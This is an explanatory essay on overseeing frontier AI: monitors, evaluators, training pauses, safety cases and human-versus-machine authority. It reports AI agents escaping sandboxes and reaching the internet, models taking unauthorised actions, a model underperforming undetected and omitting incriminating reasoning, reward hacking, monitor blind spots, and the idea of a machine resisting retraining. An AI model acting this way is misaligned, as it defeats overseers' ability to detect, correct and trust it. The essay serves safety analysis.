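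Limiting access is the most dependable measure because it reduces the damage from an error, whatever the cause. Three US agencies put it first in a list of ten voluntary practices they published on 16 October. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, they advise developers to give agents only the access a task requires and to let those agents contact only approved network addresses. But an agent with no access is useless, so developers have to grant some and monitor how the agent uses it.

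### Machines that watch machines

Nobody can read everything that thousands of agents do, so other AI models do most of the monitoring. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's system. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each word or part of a word, and pass possible problems to larger, more expensive AI models, which examine the agent's actions, its reasoning and the whole sequence of events. If these models find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages staff. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitors.

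This rule avoids the mistake of Knight Capital's staff, who looked for the fault while their system was still trading. But OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting a concern, so an agent could run for an hour before anybody stops it, taking 3,600 actions at a rate of 60 a minute. Anthropic's new classifier for its security tests blocks a flagged action before it runs, then ends the task and alerts a person. This design is better wherever one action could do lasting harm, although it will also interrupt some harmless work.

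Someone also has to check the monitor. People discover its false alarms when they investigate them, but a danger it misses may leave no trace. Developers can estimate how often it misses violations by planting some. If they plant 200 and the monitor catches 190, the miss rate is 5 per cent, but only for the kinds of violation the testers thought of. The US agencies recommend that both people and AI systems attack monitors in this way, and that operators place "canaries", decoys that reveal when an agent has gone somewhere it should not.

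A second monitor, like a second human reviewer, may repeat the first one's mistakes. If each monitor misses 10 per cent of violations and their errors are independent, only 1 per cent will get past both. That rises to 5 per cent if the second monitor misses half of what the first missed.

Human reviewers can undo a monitor's work by dismissing its correct warnings. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training tasks as false alarms, which left the tasks in use longer than they should have been. This mistake is easier to make when dangerous actions are rare, because most alerts can then be false. If 100 of a million actions a day are dangerous, a monitor that catches 95 of them but also flags one in every thousand harmless actions will send reviewers about 1,000 false alarms as well. About ten of every eleven alerts would be false, and reviewers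 used to dismissing those might easily dismiss the real one too. Anthropic is tightening its criteria for dismissing a warning.

Even an accurate monitor cannot catch problems in transcripts it doesn't review. Before July, Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of its evaluation transcripts, after the fact. If three transcripts out of 1,000 contain a break-in and the company reviews a random 5 per cent, it has about a one in seven chance of seeing at least one of the three (1 − 0.95³ ≈ 0.14).

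### Outside evaluators

Evaluators from outside the company can look for such gaps. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, and Redwood Research, which studies AI control, examined OpenAI's internal monitoring in a pilot review earlier in 2026. They found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI said it had since fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes.

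METR has also assessed several developers together in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which examines whether the agents they use internally could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The report looks for means, motive and opportunity, somewhat as a criminal investigation would, and concludes that the agents plausibly had all three. This does not mean that any agent had tried, but it makes relying on alignment alone harder to justify.

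In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to embedding outside evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). An evaluator inside the company can see much more than one who receives a finished report. But evaluators depend on the company for access, so they may hesitate to publish findings that could lead the company to withdraw it. The arrangement would be more convincing if they could publish without the company's approval and return to check whether the company had fixed the problems they found.

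### Reasoning that is harder to read

Much of the monitoring relies on a model's chain of thought, the working notes it writes before it acts or answers. If an agent writes that it will fake a test result, a monitor can raise the alarm before the agent does so. Gizmodo notes that several OpenAI researchers, including the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, co-wrote a 2025 paper that called this kind of monitoring valuable but "fragile".

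Training can easily make a model's reasoning notes less useful for oversight. If the program that grades a model's work also reads its notes and deducts points for admissions of cheating, the model may learn to cheat without writing the admission. Anthropic tries hard to avoid grading the notes, but found that it had done so by accident in a fraction of its training runs. OpenAI made the same kind of mistake and published an analysis of it. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly endorses that analysis and argues that outsiders should check whether companies have enough evidence for their claims about risk.

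When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, it said the model was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. The model's documentation, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, describes a "substantial decrease" in monitorability. Astra was less likely to include incriminating information in its notes. When OpenAI pushed it to evade the monitors, it underperformed on tests undetected, and it sometimes carried out assigned sabotage tasks undetected too.

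Astra is also better at controlling what its notes contain. Forkast reports that Astra scored 60.9 per cent on this measure, up from 16.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and calls the change an improvement. But the change is worse for monitoring, because a model with this control can also leave things out of its notes.

OpenAI pointed out that most of this evidence comes from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. It also found no sign that Astra hides reasoning inside innocent text. In the simulation based on its staff's coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

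The last result is limited because flags count only the misbehaviour that a monitor detects. Suppose each model misbehaves 100 times. If the monitor flags 80 cases with the older model and 40 with the newer one, the flags fall by half even though the behaviour hasn't changed. OpenAI's monitors examine actions as well as notes, so this is unlikely to explain the whole drop. But as notes become less informative, a drop in flags becomes weaker evidence of good behaviour.

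The design of future models could make the problem worse. Astra uses a looped Transformer, which passes information through the same network layers several times, so this kind of model can do more of its work without writing anything down. According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent, because other companies might extend the technique until people could no longer read a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting organisation, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard.

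OpenAI has concluded that it needs to audit models in ways other than reading their notes. It can use its detectors of internal activity, though a reviewer can check a sentence much more easily than a pattern of numbers inside a network. OpenAI has also published some of its monitorability tests and added results for several older models, so that other developers can measure the same decline in their own systems.

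### Stopping the training

Monitoring helps little unless someone acts on the results. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes company policies that set conditions for halting development when safeguards are inadequate. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires strong safeguards during development for a model that reaches the "Critical" level of a dangerous capability, even if the company never plans to release it.

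The main pauses of 2026 affected reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. OpenAI and Anthropic described the first two pauses in August. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports the end of the third.

| Pause | What stopped | Trigger | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
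| OpenAI, August, two weeks | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | The Hugging Face breach, and signs that Astra might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring |
| Anthropic, summer, several weeks | Higher-risk training environments and security tests of unreleased models | Unauthorised actions by Claude models in tests run by outsiders | Real-time classifiers and better sandboxes |
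| OpenAI, September, 11 days | Training and internal use of its most capable models | A model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access | Repairs after a test attack, and a block on internet access |

OpenAI's August pause lasted longer for some work than for the rest. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to its later post *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic likewise resumed most of its training but kept some high-risk environments closed until staff could review them by hand. According to Nolan (2026), one trigger for Anthropic's pause was a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. Anthropic told Axios that it had wanted time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026).

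Before resuming training on 1 October, OpenAI had teams of AI agents attack its defences. The agents escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems, reached the live internet and communicated across barriers meant to separate them. After the repairs, OpenAI reported that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. The test gave the company much better grounds for resuming than a fixed waiting period would have, but the reported result does not rule out routes that take more effort. OpenAI also decided for itself when the repairs were good enough.

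All three pauses came after agents had crossed a boundary. An earlier correction at Anthropic is a better example to follow. In February, staff noticed that Mythos Preview, then in training, was writing notes to "the reviewer" even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It was also adding excessive disclaimers to earn a reward intended for honesty. Anthropic corrected the training tasks and resumed training from a copy of the model saved three days earlier. Developers save such copies regularly, so training is one of the few activities in which people can undo a mistake almost completely, provided they notice it before the model has acted outside its sandbox.

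In April, Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10 per cent of them for faults such as broken tasks or rewards that a model could collect by cheating. To test the effects of such faults, the company later trained a model on 80 environments where cheating was possible. In simulations, this model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other organisations' systems. Anthropic's released models behaved less badly in the same simulations. The experiment suggests that fixing training tasks can make models safer, though Anthropic says that cheating in training is not the only cause of misalignment.

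Pausing can also help people learn what to test for. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how staff using a new model for long tasks saw failures that OpenAI's existing tests had not caught. The company paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring of whole tasks and restored limited access. Wiener wanted roughly this kind of feedback through people.

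### Safety cases

A company could also have to justify a training run before starting it. It could do this with a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a particular context. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the method to safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI developers use it to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy.

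For a training run, the main claim might be that the agents cannot cause serious harm outside it. One supporting claim would be that they have no route to the internet, supported by the results of test attacks. Another would be that monitors catch attempts to escape, supported by the miss rate on planted violations. The format helps a reviewer find the weakest claim and ask for more evidence.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued on 28 September that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists some of the proposed safeguards. Automated graders would not see a model's reasoning, and developers would store records of agents' actions where nobody could alter them. The guidelines do not cover the use of a model after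 training.

OpenAI's proposed safety principles would give more people the power to stop a training run. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior managers would review each safety case, and any one of them could veto the run. A run would also pause automatically if nobody acknowledged an urgent alert in time. Under the older *Preparedness Framework*, an internal safety group makes recommendations that the company's leadership can reject. The individual veto is an improvement, although everyone who holds it still works for a company that wants to train the model.

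OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". It doubts that it can make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings behaviour nobody has seen before. Anthropic's experience supports this doubt. After investigating its models' unauthorised actions, it acknowledged that its pre-release audits "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". A safety case written at the time would probably have cited those audits as evidence. Developers should therefore state in the safety case what finding would make them stop, and keep access limited even when the argument looks sound.

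### Slowing the whole industry

A company that pauses alone may fall behind its competitors. On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (Fortune, 2026). They did not ask for a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out, and they left open when anyone should use the tools to slow development.

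Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares AI companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma because, like high-frequency traders, none of them gains by slowing down alone. An agreement can solve this only if each company can check that the others are keeping to it. Anthropic therefore supports a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" for coordinating the pace of AI development.

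Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic partly support him, since nobody forced either company to stop. But the pauses lasted only weeks, and the companies had already let agents reach systems they should not have touched. A danger that took a year to fix would be a much harder test of a company's willingness to wait.

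President Donald Trump rejected any slowdown and said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", the Associated Press reports in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026). A country that slows down alone has the same problem as a company that does, which is why the letter's signatories wanted an international effort. But the US government had already slowed individual models. Fortune reports that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6.

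Delay can also reduce safety. While testing its sandboxes, OpenAI found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, that could have let attackers run their own code on other people's systems. Brotli's maintainers have since released corrected versions. If developers hold back models that can find such flaws, some will go unfixed for longer. This is a good reason to let defenders use capable models under tight access limits, but it does not justify training the next model before anyone can contain it.

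On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, but it is voluntary, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). An auditor could make the companies' claims about their monitoring more credible, but a company that dislikes the findings can leave the accord. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to form a standards body by early 2027, according to Zvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*.

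OpenAI has since proposed that developers agree on capability limits and show that their safeguards are adequate before exceeding each one. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that the company wants the first check to cover how well people can monitor a model. This is a sensible place to start after the decline in Astra, but OpenAI has not proposed a threshold or explained how a developer would pass the check.

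## When should the machine prevail over the person?

A person's intervention doesn't always improve the result, although developers who add monitors, vetoes and stop buttons expect it to. In one kind of aviation emergency, regulators require pilots to follow a machine even if a human controller orders the opposite. They made this rule explicit after a collision killed 71 people.

### Two orders over Überlingen

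On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner with 69 people on board and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots were converging at right angles over southern Germany. Both were at 36,000 feet and carried TCAS, a system that tracks nearby aircraft through their transponders. TCAS first warns a crew of traffic and then, if the danger continues, issues a resolution advisory, an instruction such as "climb" or "descend". The two aircraft's computers coordinate their advisories so that one crew climbs and the other descends. The pilots carry out the manoeuvre by hand.

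The BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigators, describes a controller in Zurich working alone while his colleague rested, a practice his managers had tolerated for years. Maintenance work had disabled the visual conflict alert on his screens, which he did not know, and his direct telephone lines. He was also guiding a late arrival from a second workstation. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger two minutes before the collision and tried eleven times to phone him. The last seconds went as follows:

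- **43 seconds before the collision:** the controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend quickly.
- **36 seconds:** TCAS told the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's pilot obeyed. In the Tupolev, an extra pilot pointed out the instruction to climb, and the pilot in command replied that the controller was guiding them down.
- **29 seconds:** the controller repeated his order.
- **13 seconds:** the Boeing's crew reported their descent by radio, but the controller did not hear them.
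- **8 seconds:** TCAS told the Tupolev to climb faster.

Either order alone would have prevented the collision. Simulations showed that the aircraft would have passed safely if both crews had followed TCAS accurately. The BFU concluded that the controller's order would also have worked if TCAS had not also ordered the Boeing to descend. The controller could not see the Boeing's descent in time because his radar picture refreshed only every 12 seconds.

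The rules did not settle which order pilots should follow. International procedures left pilots free to use their best judgement, while the Tupolev's operations manual gave air traffic control the highest priority. DW reported at the time that European officials thought pilots had to obey the onboard system, whereas Russian officials expected them to consider both orders and decide for themselves.

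The investigators rejected that freedom because a pilot has no better information for the decision than TCAS has. Coordination is another reason. A crew that uses its own judgement may choose a manoeuvre that would be safe if the other aircraft flew straight on, but the other crew may be following TCAS. It can therefore be more dangerous for only one crew to obey the system than for neither to obey it.

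Under the present rule, published by Britain's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) as *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, pilots must follow an advisory immediately, even against a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. They must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction. Once a pilot reports an advisory, the controller may not try to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reports "clear of conflict". But warnings of a stall, windshear or nearby ground take precedence over TCAS, according to ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency.

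Many pilots still do not comply. In *What's going on up there?*, Drozdowski and Michalski used radar data covering nine million flight hours and classified only 38 per cent of advisories as followed and 58 per cent as ignored or flown against. IFATCA, the air traffic controllers' federation, reports from the same research that 34 per cent of responses went in the opposite direction. Responses were much better 12 seconds after the advisory, but pilots flew almost a third of advisories incorrectly. A rule that the machine prevails does not remove human error when a person still has to move the controls. Airbus offers an autopilot and flight director function that helps crews follow the advisory.

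### A system that takes the controls

Fighter aircraft give the machine more authority over the pilot. DefenceTalk reports that US Air Force F-16s flew into the ground 34 times between 1992 and 2004, killing 24 people. Nothing was wrong with the aircraft in these crashes, but the pilot may have lost consciousness in a tight turn, become disoriented, or concentrated too hard on a target.

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. If it is almost too late for the pilot to pull up, the system rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up by itself. Popular Science describes two F-16 pilots who passed out over Nevada about six months apart and survived because the software took over.

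Lockheed Martin, the F-16's manufacturer, credits the ground collision avoidance system with saving 13 pilots in 12 incidents on its page *Auto GCAS*. The EurAsian Times' *F-22 'Disaster Averted'* reports that it also saved three F-22s. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* estimates that the system can prevent 98 per cent of F-16 crashes into the ground, which account for three quarters of deaths in that aircraft. These organisations all have an interest in the system's success, but the individual saves are unusually good evidence because an unconscious pilot could not have pulled up.

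The pilot can override Auto GCAS, according to Defence Blog. The override reduces protection only a little, since a pilot who has passed out cannot use it, though a disoriented one might use it wrongly. It also guards against an automatic function that pilots struggle to stop, as on the Boeing 737 MAX. A machine should therefore take over in an emergency only if its designers have good evidence that it handles that emergency better than a pilot, and a conscious pilot should usually be able to take back control.

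### Are people and AI better together?

Aircraft emergencies are an extreme case, because the pilot has only seconds to act or is unconscious. Even in slower decisions, a person and a machine together can do worse than one of them alone, contrary to a common assumption. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. The combination did better on average than people alone, but adding a person often did not improve on the AI's performance.

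Whether people and software did better together depended on which was better alone. In one experiment, software detected fake hotel reviews with 73 per cent accuracy and people with 55 per cent, and together they reached 69. In another, people identified birds with 81 per cent accuracy and software with 73, and together they reached 90. A person who is worse at a task is probably worse at telling when the machine has got it wrong. The off-switch game gives a similar result in theory, since a robot gains nothing by deferring to someone who errs too often.

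The combinations lost most in tasks where people chose between given options. Results were significantly better in tasks where people created something, such as a text, but few of the experiments covered such work. The comparison is demanding, because an employer may not know in advance whether the person or the machine is better. The experiments measured performance, so they provide little evidence about whether a person can contest a decision or who answers for it.

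Later studies suggest that the division of work matters more than whether a person takes part. In MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening with about 106,000 women, software sorted the scans by risk. One radiologist read most of the scans and two read those with the highest risk, while in the comparison group two radiologists read every scan. Hernström and colleagues reported in 2025 that screening with AI detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and required 44 per cent fewer readings. The trial shows that software can direct radiologists' attention to where it is most useful, but it did not test the software alone, so it cannot show that the combination outperforms the software.

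In Anthropic's test with 1,053 dangerous commands, a classifier caught far more than the human testers did. If either could stop a command, the two together would have stopped 943. If a tester's approval could overrule the classifier, they would have stopped only 143. To prevent rare and serious harm, it therefore makes sense to let either the person or the machine block an action. This causes more false alarms, because each will also block some harmless actions.

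The Polish colonoscopy study of 2025 raises the possibility that doctors search less carefully after months of working with AI. If they do, a one-afternoon experiment will overstate what they can contribute later.

### Who may correct the machine?

People can also misuse control deliberately. A machine that accepts every correction adds to the power of whoever gives the orders, including someone who wants to seize a government. In 1950, Wiener feared that a small group would use machines to control everyone else.

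*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that a person who seizes power has always needed soldiers and officials to carry out his orders, and some of them may refuse. If AI systems can do their work, he needs far fewer people. Anthropic makes the same point in its constitution for Claude and asks the model to refuse to help, as one of the "many hands" that such a project requires.

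One safeguard is to require several people to agree before a machine accepts a dangerous order or a change to its goals. Suppose each of three keyholders has a 10 per cent chance of joining in an abuse. If they decide independently, all three will join in only one case in 1,000. But if the same leader appoints all three for their loyalty, the second and third keys add almost no protection. Shared control is also slow. If each keyholder can be reached in time in nine emergencies out of ten, all three can be reached in only 73 per cent. It is therefore better to require several people to agree before starting or changing something dangerous, but to let any one of them stop it. Even then, a conspirator acting alone could stop a system that was protecting the public.

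Operators could also log every instruction in a record that nobody can alter. A log deters people who expect to face a court or an auditor, and it helps investigators find out who gave an order. But someone has to read it in time, and a person who expects to control the courts after seizing power has little to fear from it.

A machine could protect people more directly by openly refusing clearly unlawful orders, such as an order to falsify election results, while still accepting shutdown, as Anthropic asks of Claude. This keeps most of the safety benefit of corrigibility, because a machine that wrongly refuses a lawful order causes delay but does not resist its overseers.

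Letting a machine refuse orders has serious limits. An operator can divide an unlawful plan into steps that each look lawful, or lie about their purpose. The operator can also train the refusal away, because a corrigible machine must accept retraining. Designers could let the machine resist retraining that it considers illegitimate, but then a machine with bad values or mistaken beliefs could resist its rightful overseers on the same grounds. No rule inside the machine can fully solve this. The machine would have to judge whom it should obey, and people made it corrigible because they could not yet trust its judgement.

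The remaining protection has to come from law that binds the operators. Legislators could forbid a company or an agency to remove certain refusals without outside approval, give inspectors access to the training records, and punish those who evade the rules. This is the soundest of the proposals, because legislators would decide in public who may correct the machine. But the law works slowly. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was still before the courts more than eight months after it began. A government that operates the machines may also ignore the law or change it. Law protects people from an abusive government only while judges, legislators and officials remain willing to enforce it, and obedient machines might reduce the government's need for them.

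### Leaving the act to the machine and the rules to people

Aviation suggests a compromise in which the machine makes each urgent decision and people keep the power to revise the rules it follows. No controller may overrule a TCAS advisory during the half-minute when it matters. Afterwards, investigators can take as long as they need to judge whether the advice was good, and engineers can change the program.

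Both aircraft at Überlingen carried a version of TCAS, the collision-avoidance system, that could reverse its advice if the other crew did the wrong thing, but not while the aircraft stayed within 100 feet of each other in height, as happens when both descend together. EUROCONTROL's *TCAS II version 7.1* (2012), a briefing for pilots by the European air traffic organisation, lists this flaw as a contributory factor at Überlingen and in a near-collision over Yaizu, Japan, in 2001, which injured 100 people. Engineers had developed a correction before the Überlingen accident. In a later simulation, the corrected program reversed its advice to the Boeing, and the aircraft would have missed each other if the Boeing's crew had responded.

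The revision also addressed a mistake that pilots kept making. The old program sometimes told them to "adjust vertical speed", which always meant to climb or descend more slowly, but many did the opposite. Version 7.1 replaced the phrase with "level off". According to *Safety analysis of upgrading to TCAS Version 7.1* (2009), engineers had based the original reversal rules partly on assumptions and judgement, and experience in service forced them to reconsider those rules.

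This was the kind of course correction Wiener wanted, in which people act on feedback from real use, but it was very slow. European rules gave airlines until 1 December 2015 to upgrade existing aircraft, more than 13 years after the collision. FlightGlobal reports that researchers found eight other cases of the reversal flaw in Europe within about five years, and that only chance prevented a collision in each. At that rate, there would have been about 21 cases between the accident and the deadline, though the true number was probably lower because some aircraft had the new version earlier. Wiener suggested that people reassess their arrangements every generation or so, which would be far too slow for a machine like this.

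The compromise is enough only if people can afford the errors the machine will make before they revise its rules. A rough estimate is

errors before revision = decisions per year × error rate × years until revision

If a system makes 10,000 decisions a year and gets one in 1,000 wrong, it will make about 30 errors in the three years it might take to revise its rules. That hardly matters for a spam filter, but a single error is too many for a system that could start a nuclear war, so revising its rules afterwards would not help.

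People also need to learn about the errors. Aircraft carry flight recorders, and independent investigators publish what they find after a crash. A hiring program's wrongful rejection of an applicant is harder to notice, and unless the program's owner checks a sample of rejections, nobody will know that its rules need changing.

Finally, people have to keep control of the rules. TCAS cannot rewrite its own logic or influence the engineers who revise it. An AI agent that learns from its work may change its own policy between reviews, and a company may run thousands of copies that all make the same mistake at once. Its developers could still let it act alone on fast, reversible tasks, but only within limits it cannot change, and they would have to decide who may change those limits. Aviation authorities revised TCAS through published proposals that several countries examined, so no airline or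 government could quietly alter the advice that other people's pilots had to obey.
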